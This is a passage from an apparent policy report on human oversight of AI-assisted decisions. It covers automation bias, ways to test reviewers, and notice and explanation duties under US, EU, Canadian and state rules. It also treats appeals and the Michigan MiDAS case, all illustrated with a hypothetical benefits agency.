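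Enforcement is also difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single mistake rarely proves that someone relied too much on a machine. An expert could check the time stamps for signs that a reviewer wasn't paying attention, or examine the information she had. In some cases nobody can establish the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider treats selection as fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. If the tool selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, the ratio is 75%, which is below the threshold. An overseer may still judge the process fair, and the threshold does not bind a court that applies discrimination law.

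One defence of the wording is that the science is unsettled. The hiring experiments conflict on whether people follow AI too much or too little, and Laux and Ruschemeier accept that the causes of automation bias in high-risk AI are uncertain. Lawmakers could hardly have prescribed a remedy that works everywhere. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirement changes as the evidence does. That addresses the uncertainty about remedies, but an organisation could still adopt the recommended measures without finding out whether its own reviewers catch errors.

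### Proposals for testing overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check human oversight. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes few resources, but the overseer could satisfy every item and still miss most errors. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while someone records which errors they detect and whether their overrides are correct. This directly measures how well they catch and correct errors, but it needs specialists, and the organisation may have to repeat it after updates or changes of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by adding a test when the checklist gives no clear answer.

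CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, seems to move in this direction. Clause 5.5, on automation bias and human factors, has two parts, 5.5.1, "Awareness of automation bias", and 5.5.2, "Testing for automation bias". The separate clause on testing suggests that the drafters did not consider awareness sufficient. But 5.5.1, 5.5.2 and the clause after them all start on the same page of the draft, so 5.5.2 is too short to set out a detailed test method. The value of the testing will depend largely on whether the final text requires a test with the deployer's own staff or lets the provider test a few people before the system goes on sale.

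Organisations can measure both rates by planting cases with known answers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known-wrong cases in training, and AESIA's "forced error" mode would do something similar. Planted cases let an organisation measure hits directly, but it would need separate evidence to know whether they also make reviewers more alert in ordinary work.

Such a test needs many more right outputs than wrong ones. Suppose the agency gives a caseworker 100 of each, and she overrides 30 of the wrong ones. She probably catches between 22% and 40% of errors overall, which is a useful estimate. But if she also overrides one right output and a colleague overrides four, the difference could easily be luck. In the earlier example, the difference between overriding 1% and 4% of right outputs determined whether review reduced errors.

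A test with too many errors also changes how people behave. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used 758 mammograms from ordinary screening, where radiologists had found 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the study, where half of the women had cancer, radiologists without AI found 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. Other differences between the settings may have contributed, but people who expect problems tend to see more of them. A caseworker who knows that half of her test flags are wrong will probably catch a larger share of the errors than she would on a normal day.

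An organisation can avoid this by checking real work afterwards. In the example with 730 errors, the reviewer accepts 9,470 outputs and overrides 530. A second expert could recheck 100 of the overrides and 400 of the accepted outputs, without seeing what the system or the reviewer had decided. The expert would expect to find about 28 correct overrides and about 15 missed errors. From these counts, the organisation can estimate the hit rate and the false-override rate. The method requires 500 careful reviews, and it fails where the expert can't establish the right answer either.

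### When the system is more accurate than the reviewer

If the reviewer replaces the system's output with her own judgement whenever she disagrees, the remaining errors are her own, so her review reduces errors only if she is more accurate than the system. Suppose the system handles 10,000 cases and is right 95% of the time, while she is right 90% of the time, on easy and hard cases alike. She corrects 450 of the 500 wrong outputs but wrongly changes 950 of the 9,500 right ones, so the number of errors rises from 500 to 1,000.

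AI systems already outperform human reviewers in some tasks. In a trial described by Sánchez, doctors who diagnosed written cases scored 74% without AI and 76% with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors often did not use the better answer available to them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI with human readers on about 116,000 cases. The AI found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.5 for the first human reader, but it recalled more women for further tests (6.5% compared with 5.5%).

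A less accurate reviewer can still help if she overrides only when she has information the system lacks. Suppose the 10,000 outputs in the earlier example are decisions on benefit claims, and 100 of the 500 wrong ones come from back pay, which a caseworker can recognise on a payslip. She overrides 90 of these, wrongly overrides 20 correct ones that look similar, and leaves the rest alone. Errors fall from 500 to 430, even if she would do worse than the model on the remaining cases. An agency could encourage this by asking her to name the document or fact that the model missed. Asking her to decide every claim afresh and impose her own answer would be a mistake.

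A reviewer may also notice that the system is less accurate than people think. Sánchez describes a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Regularly comparing its predictions with what happened to patients could have exposed the problem, though overriding individual predictions would not have fixed the model. A system's accuracy still needs to be checked in use, even when the provider has documented it.

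Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In one before-and-after study, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine in their work and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, since something else could have changed in the meantime. If the effect is real, an agency that tests its caseworkers only in the month it introduces a model will overestimate how many errors they catch later.

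## Telling a person about an adverse decision

Reviewers miss errors partly because they lack facts that the affected person has. At the hypothetical benefits agency, the claimant could explain in one phone call that the money on her record was back pay. She will call only if she knows that the agency has suspended her benefit and why. Telling people about adverse decisions can therefore expose errors even when caseworkers accept every flag.

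### The parts of a notice

A refusal or a penalty clearly calls for a notice, but delay is a harder case. If a flag sends a new claim to a fraud queue for six weeks, the claimant has neither money nor a decision, and a duty to give notice that is triggered by a decision may not apply yet.

The deployer normally sends the notice, because it made the decision and has the person's address. But it may not know why the model flagged the person. The software company would have to build the system to attach the main reasons to each flag, since caseworkers could hardly work them out afterward for 834 flags a month.

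Timing determines whether a notice can prevent harm or only help to repair it. Suppose the agency posts a letter 14 days before it stops a payment. The letter takes three days to arrive, the claimant needs five to get payslips from a former employer, and the agency needs three to read them and cancel the suspension. That leaves three days. If the agency posts the same letter on the day it stops the payment, the claimant goes 11 days without the payment.

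A message in an online account costs almost nothing to send, but people who have stopped claiming may never log in. A letter reaches people without internet access but may go to an old address. An agency will reach more people if it uses both and follows up when a claimant doesn't open the online message. It should also write in a language the claimant reads, which it could ask about on the claim form.

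The text of the notice can cover the decision, the AI's part in it, the reasons, a contact point and the right to appeal. Lawmakers have combined these in different ways. The AI's part is easy to confuse with the reasons. "A model flagged your claim" discloses that AI was involved but doesn't explain the decision. A claimant who wants to prove the agency wrong is helped more by a reason, such as "You did not declare a payment of €1,840". She needs to know about the model if she suspects that the same fault has affected other people, or if she wants a person to look at her case.

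### The federal duty of 2024

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the memorandum known as M-24-10, was unusually direct in requiring federal agencies to notify individuals when the use of AI resulted in "an adverse decision or action that specifically concerns them". The examples were a denial of benefits and a finding that a transaction was fraudulent. The duty covered only "rights-impacting" AI, not systems that affected safety alone.

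The notice had to include a clear and accessible way to contact the agency and information about any right to appeal. OMB told agencies only what they "should consider" about the notice's timing, languages and formats. An agency could therefore have complied by sending a letter in English that arrived after payments had stopped.

M-24-10 required agencies to "abide by any existing obligations" to explain their decisions, but created no new ones. A footnote described what a good explanation might contain. OMB accepted that it may be technically impossible to explain exactly how a machine learning system reached its conclusion, but said agencies should still describe the general nature of the decision through the data it relied on, the AI's design and the wider process around it. Explanations should be "technologically valid, meaningful, useful, and as simply stated as possible", with more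 detail for higher-risk decisions.

This advice is sensible but incomplete. The benefits agency could follow it by giving every claimant the same accurate description of its data sources and model, without telling any of them what was wrong with their own claim.

The duty applied only so far as it was consistent with other law and government-wide guidance, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive it for a particular system. Immediate notice might be inappropriate during an active law enforcement investigation, so the agency could wait until a later stage, such as shortly before a trial. The memorandum also gave the public no rights, so a person who never received a notice could not have sued under it.

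OMB did not require agencies to let people opt out of AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. The neighbouring clause on notification had no such exemption, and it gave a finding of fraud as one of its examples. The drafters evidently thought that people accused of fraud should be told the result even if they could not opt out.

A separate clause required the agency to give people "reasonable and timely notice" of the use of AI when they interacted with a service that relied on it and was likely to affect them. If feasible, the agency had to give this notice before the AI took an action with a significant impact on them.

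### What changed in M-25-21

OMB's M-25-21 lists seven minimum practices for high-impact AI: testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, remedies or appeals, and feedback from users and the public. None requires an agency to tell a person that AI contributed to a decision against them. The closest is the sixth, which requires that affected individuals have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate".

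An official could argue that access to an appeal implies notice, since people can't appeal a decision they don't know about. That reading is reasonable, but at most it requires telling people about the decision, not that AI was used. The risk management section mentions notice to individuals only for pilot programmes, which are exempt from the minimum practices. When possible, people who may interact with a pilot should be able to opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.

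The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) criticised the removal of express notice of adverse actions on the day of publication, saying it weakened transparency for people affected by automated decisions. Its overall view was fairly favourable, because agencies still had to test their systems, assess their impact, offer appeals and stop using AI that was not safe or fair enough.

The official reasons are general. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the administration promised to end "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" on federal AI while keeping strong protections for privacy and civil rights. It did not explain why it considered notice to affected individuals an unnecessary restriction.

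In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two texts closely. The newer one is about a third shorter (roughly 9,700 words against 14,700), and they often found it hard to tell whether a passage was cut for policy reasons or to save space. They think the notice and opt-out clauses were removed deliberately, and see this as a sign of a shift from individual rights and redress towards managing risk in general. Friedler worked in the Biden White House and contributed to M-24-10, so she is not a neutral observer. Their interpretation fits the two deletions better than it fits the appeals clause, which survived.

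Despite the deletion, M-25-21 leaves other notice duties in place. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency that denies a written application generally has to give prompt notice and briefly state its grounds. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients timely notice with detailed reasons before ending their benefits. A federal claimant should therefore still learn that her benefit is ending and why, but the agency no longer has to mention the model unless another rule requires it.

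### Notice and explanation in the AI Act

The EU AI Act covers this subject in two articles. Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make, or help make, decisions about people to inform those people that they are subject to the use of a high-risk AI system. The notice only has to disclose that the system is used, so a line on a claim form would be enough. A recital adds that the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation, but recitals only guide interpretation and impose no duties of their own.

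Article 86 starts with a decision. In the wording reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, an affected person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Several conditions apply:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III.
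- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition depends on what the person thinks, so the agency cannot refuse merely because it disagrees that the suspension harmed her. But she has to ask, and the article sets no deadline for the answer.

Steptoe's *What Are the Rights Provided by the EU AI Act* lists the exclusions from the right to an explanation. The right does not cover systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply. EU or national law can also restrict it, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

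Because of that last exclusion, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, doubts that Article 86 will add much to the older right in the GDPR. The doubt is fair for solely automated decisions, which the GDPR already covers. Article 86 is more useful where a caseworker makes the final decision based on the model's flag. Under the GDPR, the agency could argue that such a decision was not solely automated and that it therefore owed no explanation.

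Supporters value explanations mainly as a means of challenging decisions and seeking redress. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who cannot see why an algorithm decided against them cannot challenge the result. Austria's social affairs ministry, in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), likewise treats an explanation as often necessary for claiming compensation or going to court. On this view, a useful test of an explanation is whether the person affected could use it to write an appeal.

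The European Union's 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 26 or Article 86. They added Article 26, but not Article 86, to the provisions on which the Commission must write guidelines, so the Commission may yet specify what a notice of use should look like.

The right to an explanation formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the date given in the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025). The requirement to give notice of use does not apply until December 2027, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The right to an explanation has little practical effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply.

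### The GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The GDPR already applies to the agency's automatic suspensions. An organisation that makes solely automated decisions with significant effects must tell people so when it collects their data. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether that phrase meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

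The EU Court of Justice largely settled the argument in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked how the agency had reached that result, and the agency withheld most of the answer as a trade secret.

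The Court held that the person is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the specific result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

This goes further than the footnote in M-24-10. The claimant has to learn what happened to her own data, so a general description of the model would not be enough. At the benefits agency, a good answer might be: "The model treated the €1,840 you received in February as income for that month. If your records had shown it as pay for earlier months, the model would not have flagged your claim." This explanation has to be true of the model, and if the model is complicated, the agency would need to rerun the claim with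 changed data to check.

A person who has to request an explanation may receive it too late to appeal. An organisation normally has one month to answer an access request, and can take two more for complex ones. Suppose a claimant has 30 days to appeal. She asks for an explanation on the fifth day, and the agency answers on the thirty-fourth. The agency has answered on time, but her deadline to appeal passed four days earlier. An agency can avoid this by including the explanation in the letter announcing its decision.

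### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have sent adverse-action notices for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must give the specific principal reasons for an adverse decision or tell the applicant that she can request them. It may not say only that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

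If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the notice to name the agency that supplied the report and state that the agency did not make the decision. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

Neither statute makes an exception for complicated models or requires the lender to mention AI. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time. It also doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so she may learn which fact to check but not what would have changed the result.

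In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, told lenders that they could not use an algorithm if they could not state the reasons for its decisions, or tick the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one. The Bureau can withdraw such circulars, and it withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, which withdrawing guidance does not change.

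### Canada, Colorado and California

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Each system has an impact level from I to IV. At level I, the department can publish a general explanation of common results. At level II, a person refused a benefit or service can ask for an explanation, and at levels III and IV the department must supply one with the refusal.

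Since a 2023 revision, the explanation has had to cover the system's role, the data and its source, the criteria, the output and how to interpret it, and the main factors behind the decision. Where appropriate, it must also tell the person how to challenge the decision. This requires more than M-24-10 or Article 86, because the person gets the AI's role and the reasons together and, at the higher levels, without having to ask.

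Colorado's 2024 AI law included a similar duty for private companies. After an adverse decision on a matter such as a job or a loan, the company would have to state the principal reasons, how and to what degree the AI system contributed, and the type and source of the data. It would also have to let the person correct wrong data and appeal the decision. The notice would have to be in plain language and in every language the company ordinarily uses with its customers. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start to 30 June 2026 to allow time for another rewrite, so the 2024 wording is more useful as a model than as a guide to a company's current duties.

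From January 2027, California's privacy regulator requires businesses already using covered technology to tell consumers, before a decision, what the technology does and what rights they have. Consumers can then ask how the technology worked in their own case and how the business used its output. The regulations do not require a separate letter when the decision goes against someone, so a consumer who forgot the advance notice may never ask.

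| Rule | What prompts it | Must the person ask? | What the person learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (replaced) | An adverse decision resulting from AI | No | The decision, a contact and any right to appeal |
| M-25-21 | Nothing | – | Nothing required |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Use of a high-risk system | No | That she is subject to the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output | Yes | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
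| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision | Yes | How the system used her data to reach the result |
| US credit law | A refusal of credit | Sometimes, for the reasons | The principal reasons |
| Canada, levels III and IV | A denial | No | The AI's role, data, reasons and ways to challenge |
| Colorado, 2024 text | An adverse decision in which AI was a substantial factor | No | The AI's role, data, reasons, correction and appeal |
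| California | Use of covered technology | Yes, for her own case | The general logic, then its use in her case |

### The voluntary standards

NIST and ISO/IEC leave nearly every detail of telling a person about an adverse decision to the organisation. In NIST's framework, MEASURE 3.3 describes processes through which affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes, and MANAGE 4.3 describes communication about incidents and errors. Neither specifies who notifies whom after an individual decision, or by when. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on reporting adverse impacts, communicating incidents and informing interested parties. Under the last, the organisation determines and documents its own obligations to inform those parties.

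Friedler and Selbst connect the gap in NIST's framework to its design. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, so in their view one with a high tolerance could follow the framework and do little or nothing. That is an extreme case, but the same reasoning applies to notice. An agency that saw little risk in not notifying claimants could conform without writing to any of them, unless a law required it to.

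### A letter to the claimant

The benefits agency might send the following letter 14 days before it stops a payment. Only the European rules would bind the agency. For each sentence of the letter, the right-hand column also names any Canadian, American and Colorado rules that would require it if they applied to the agency.

| Sentence in the letter | What would require it |
|---|---|
| "We plan to stop your housing benefit on 20 March because we think you have income you did not declare." | M-24-10 for the decision; Canada and Colorado for the reason |
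| "A computer model flagged your claim, and no member of staff has checked it yet." | Article 26(11) for the use of a model; Canada and Colorado for its role; Article 86 on request |
| "Tax office records show that you received €1,840 in February, and your claim form does not mention it." | Canada and Colorado; the GDPR on request |
| "If this was pay for earlier months, the model would not have flagged your claim." | No rule expressly, though it is one way to meet the GDPR duty |
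| "If our information is wrong, send us your payslips and we will correct it." | Colorado; the GDPR gives a right to correction |
| "You can call the benefits team on this number, or visit the office on Mill Street." | M-24-10 |
| "You can appeal until 20 April, and a person will review your case." | M-24-10 and Canada for the right to appeal; Colorado for human review, where technically feasible |
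| "If you reply before 20 March, we will keep paying you until we have read your answer." | None of these rules |
| "Ask us for this letter in another language or in large print." | Colorado, for languages the company already uses; M-24-10 only as something to consider |

Article 26(11) requires only half a sentence of the letter. The promise to keep paying, which probably matters most to someone whose rent is due, depends on benefits law or the agency's goodwill. The agency would also have to keep this promise, so if staff take three weeks to open replies, it would owe three more weeks of payments, including to people committing fraud.

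### Michigan's MiDAS

Things can go wrong even when an organisation sends notices, as they did at Michigan's unemployment agency. In October 2013, the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' records with information from employers. Until 2015, the system could find a person guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case.

Some of the mismatches arose because MiDAS could spread a person's pay for a quarter evenly over all 13 weeks. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven, she would seem to have earned about $460 in every week she claimed.

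The system then sent a questionnaire, often only to the person's online benefits account. Many recipients had found work and had no reason to log in. They had ten days to answer questions such as whether they had intentionally given false information. According to claimants who later sued, the form did not tell them why they were under suspicion. If they did not reply, the system could treat that as grounds for a fraud finding. The decision could go to the same unread account, and the 30 days to appeal began. People had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Some first heard of the finding when the state seized their tax refund or part of their wages.

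The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement and reversed about 93% of them. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

MiDAS probably does not count as AI. By most accounts it applied rules that people had written, and OMB excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules" from its definition. The AI Act's definition also leaves out software that only executes such rules. M-24-10 would probably not have covered a system like this even if it had applied to states as well as federal agencies. Canada's directive would cover MiDAS if a federal department used it, because the directive applies to any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement.

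The case is therefore strong evidence about notice, though weak evidence about machine learning. The agency had a form, a deadline and an appeal period, so an auditor with a checklist might have passed it. A duty to send a notice would have changed little. The agency needed to know how many people had opened the questionnaire, and it should not have treated a failure to reply as a confession.

### Whether people understand notices and act on them

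Field experiments suggest that the wording of a benefit letter matters but that a letter alone has modest effects. In 2015 the economists Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli reported an experiment with the US tax authority on about 35,000 people who had not claimed a tax credit despite an earlier notice. A second notice much like the first led about 14% of recipients to claim. A shorter, clearer version raised that to about 23%, so most recipients still did not claim the credit.

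Help can matter as much as information. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Within nine months, 6% of those who were not contacted had enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent information and 18% of those also offered help with the application. This is a good reason to include in a notice of an adverse decision a phone number that someone answers.

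These experiments tested offers, and people may respond differently to an accusation of fraud. Some will act faster because they are about to lose money, while others may be too frightened to contact the agency. The effects would probably be in the same direction, but the benefits agency should not expect the same percentages.

Explanations of algorithmic decisions have been studied less. In 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues presented people with hypothetical decisions, for example about loans and insurance, and varied the style of explanation. The style affected how fair a decision seemed mainly when participants could compare several styles, but a real claimant gets only one letter. Perceived fairness is also the wrong measure for a notice, because a soothing explanation might persuade a wrongly accused person not to appeal. The agency would learn more by randomly sending claimants one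 of two versions of its letter and comparing how many wrongly flagged claimants in each group reply in time with the evidence that clears them.

### Fraud investigations, trade secrets and too many notices

Investigators object that a notice warns the guilty. Someone who learns that the agency is examining her bank records may move the money, and anyone who learns of a threshold from an explanation knows how to stay below it. This objection is sound while an investigation is open and the agency has taken nothing away. It is much weaker once payment stops, because the claimant then knows that something is wrong, and withholding notice mainly keeps honest people from clearing their names. At the benefits agency, 71% of flags are wrong, so most of the people not notified would be innocent.

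M-24-10 handled this by delaying notice, which is better than a permanent exemption. The agency can also state the fact behind its decision without revealing its method. If it writes "You did not declare €1,840", the claimant has something to answer, and the agency hasn't disclosed the model's other signals. Anyone who gets this letter still learns that the agency checks tax records. An agency might reasonably accept that disclosure when it is dealing with a mistake in the records, but not when it is dealing with an organised fraud ring.

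Companies also object that an explanation would expose their trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice ruled out a blanket refusal on this ground. A company that believes its secrets are at risk must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. Colorado's 2024 text let a company withhold trade secrets but required it to tell the consumer that it had done so and on what basis. California's regulations exempt trade secrets and information that would weaken fraud prevention.

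The European procedure protects claimants better because the company does not judge its own case. But it is slow, so it is of little use to someone whose rent is due in a few days. The conflict should arise less often than companies suggest, since the main reason for one decision reveals very little about a model, and a competitor would need thousands of explanations to reconstruct it.

Notice fatigue is a stronger objection to some notices than to others. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all missed a clause in the terms that required them to give up their first-born child. Claimants are likely to overlook a line about AI on a claim form too. Of the 30,000 who see it each month, 29,166 will not be flagged and will have little reason to remember it.

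The other 834 each receive an adverse-decision notice when they have something to lose. These letters seem unlikely to wear people out unless the agency sends so many warnings about minor mismatches that claimants stop opening them. The risk of fatigue is a reason to keep notices of use short and put the effort into the letter that tells someone her payments are about to stop.

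## Human review and appeal of a decision

A claimant may learn from a letter that a benefits agency has stopped her payments, but someone has to reconsider the decision before she gets them back. In a human review, an official at the same organisation looks at the case again. In an appeal, the claimant asks for a different result, sometimes from an outside body such as a tribunal. The rules often use the two terms loosely, and one process can include both.

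### What a person can ask for

Under M-24-10, a US memorandum that has since been replaced, federal agencies had to provide "timely human consideration and potential remedy, if appropriate" through a "fallback and escalation system". A person could ask to have their case moved from the automated process to an official who could correct the decision. The duty applied only where practicable, but an agency that could not offer an appeal had to create some other form of human oversight.

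M-24-10 also required agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of the AI and have a human handle their case instead. AI used solely against fraud was exempt, and agencies could also waive the requirement if the human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship. A claimant facing a federal fraud model could therefore have appealed the result but not opted out of the model.

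OMB's M-25-21 requires access to timely human review and "a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate". This is stronger than the old clause because it drops "where practicable" and covers all high-impact AI, including systems that affect only safety. But OMB does not define "appropriate", and it is unclear whether "when appropriate" limits the review as well as the appeal. M-25-21 also removes the duty to find an alternative when an appeal is impossible, and keeps the opt-out only for pilot programmes.

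Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention in a solely automated decision, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. These rights apply when the organisation relies on a contract or on consent. If it relies on a law that authorises the decision, as a benefits agency probably would, that law must contain suitable safeguards, so a benefits claimant's rights may depend on national benefits law.

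NIST treats appeals partly as a source of data. Under MEASURE 3.3, an organisation evaluates the system using the problems people report and the outcomes they appeal. Under MANAGE 4.1, the organisation's monitoring plan includes "appeal and override".

| | Human review | Opting out of the AI | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (replaced) | Where practicable | Where practicable, but not for fraud detection | "Timely" |
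| M-25-21 | Yes, though "when appropriate" may limit it | Only in pilots, when possible | "Timely" |
| GDPR Article 22(3) | Yes, with a right to contest | By refusing consent, if the decision depends on it | One month, or three for complex requests |
| NIST, MEASURE 3.3 and MANAGE 4.1 | An appeal process, with no detail | Not mentioned | None |

### Contestability, step by step

A right to appeal is of little use if the claimant cannot find out what to dispute or the reviewer cannot reconstruct what happened. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) use "contestability" to mean the ability to challenge a decision effectively. They argue that an agency has to design for contestability starting with the choice of whether to automate at all. Their recommendations followed a workshop of officials, technology companies,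 researchers and advocates.

Designers first need to know what can go wrong. The model might have learned from biased data, its rules might misstate the law, or the data about one person might be out of date. An official might also misread a sound recommendation. A claimant can correct a wrong income figure with a payslip, but she can hardly discover from her own case that the training data were biased.

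The claimant should be able to start a challenge herself or through a relative, adviser or lawyer. Landau and colleagues point out that many people on low incomes cannot afford a lawyer, and that free legal services have little capacity. They want a process that people can use whatever their language, education or income. At the benefits agency, the claimant should be able to start a challenge with just a phone call, without first filling in a form.

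The reviewer should not be the caseworker who confirmed the flag. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the US Supreme Court required an impartial decision-maker who had not taken part in the original determination. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to consider any new information the affected person provides. Landau and colleagues say that people who decide appeals, including administrative law judges, need special training in the risks of automated systems.

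The reviewer needs a file containing the claim, the tax record, the notice, the claimant's evidence and the data the model used. She also needs the version of the model that flagged the claim. If the software company updates the model in April, rerunning a March claim may produce no flag, and nobody will know why the old version did. Landau and colleagues therefore recommend version control, records detailed enough to reproduce a decision, and contracts that stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge.

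An appeal reviewer who sees the fraud score first may give it too much weight, as the first caseworker might have done, but without it she may miss the fact in dispute. As in a first review, she could record her own view before looking at the score and the reasons for it. The extra time this takes matters less on appeal, because few cases get that far.

The reviewer must apply the law, not the model's criteria. Landau and colleagues use the example of a health programme that covers treatment if it is a "medical necessity". The patient must be able to prove necessity using factors that are not in the automated system.

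A deadline of "timely" could mean three days or three months. One month, the normal GDPR limit, is too long for someone whose rent is due next week. The agency could tie its deadline to the next payment date, or keep paying until it has decided the appeal.

Besides correcting the decision and paying the arrears, the agency has to correct the claimant's data. If it leaves the €1,840 of back pay on her record as February income, the model may flag her again next month.

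### Should AI decisions have separate appeals?

In a letter on the draft of M-24-10, Stanford RegLab (2023), a research group that works with government agencies on data science, warned against a special appeals process for AI. Most benefits systems already have human review and appeals. The signatories included a former California Supreme Court justice and a former senior official in Social Security appeals. They argued that appeals against AI-informed and purely human decisions "are not inherently different".

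They were also concerned about capacity. American unemployment offices handle more than 200,000 applications a week, and according to the letter, the need for review and appeals in high-volume systems has created its own "crisis of due process". If every tool used in handling a claim triggered a new right, a special process could bring a service "to its knees". Their extreme example is the Postal Service, which has used software for decades to read handwritten digits and could not offer everyone a human alternative.

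The objection to a separate appeals process is convincing because a claimant often can't tell whether the model or the caseworker made the mistake, so she wouldn't know which appeal to file. Two processes could also produce different decisions about the same suspension. OMB addressed this in both memoranda by letting agencies extend their existing appeals to decisions made with AI.

Existing appeals processes may need to change when AI makes the first determination. Stanford RegLab accepts that they may need to guard against over-reliance on that determination. They may also give reviewers no access to the model's data and no way to record that the model caused the error.

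The RegLab letter disagrees more sharply with Landau and colleagues about explanations. It warns that individual explanations of an AI system may be technically infeasible or uninformative, and asks OMB not to require extensive ones. Landau and colleagues argue that if people could lose a benefit, designers must choose a technique that those people or their representatives can understand, and that some techniques may be unsuitable. The RegLab position is sensible for software that reads handwriting or searches for precedents. It is harder to accept for a model that stops someone's income, because people cannot answer an accusation without knowing the facts behind it.

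### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose the benefits agency wrongly denies 300 claims. Of the people affected, 90% receive a notice they can use, 10% of those appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed:

**300 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 21.6**

The agency corrects about 22 errors, or 7%. Of the other 278 people, 30 never receive a usable notice, about 5 appeal and lose, and 243 receive a notice but do not appeal. Changing one step at a time shows how much room for improvement each offers:

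| Change | Errors corrected, of 300 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Everyone receives a usable notice | 24 |
| Every appeal succeeds | 27 |
| Both of these | 30 |
| 20% of people with a usable notice appeal | 43 |
| 50% of people with a usable notice appeal | 108 |

The appeal rate limits the number of corrected errors the most. Even perfect notices and perfect reviewers would correct only 30 errors if only one person in ten appealed. But the steps are not fully independent, because a clearer notice might also persuade more people to appeal.

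By the same arithmetic, requiring an understandable model can leave more errors uncorrected. Suppose such a model doubled the appeal rate to 20% but produced 10% more wrongful denials. Appeals would correct 48 of the 330 errors and leave 282, slightly more than the 278 left by the original model. An agency should therefore compare how many errors remain after appeals, not just how easy each model's decisions are to challenge.

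### Appeal and reversal rates in US health insurance

Health insurance has some of the best data on appeals. American insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a treatment. In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the health policy research organisation KFF examined the private plans that provide Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people. It found that these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

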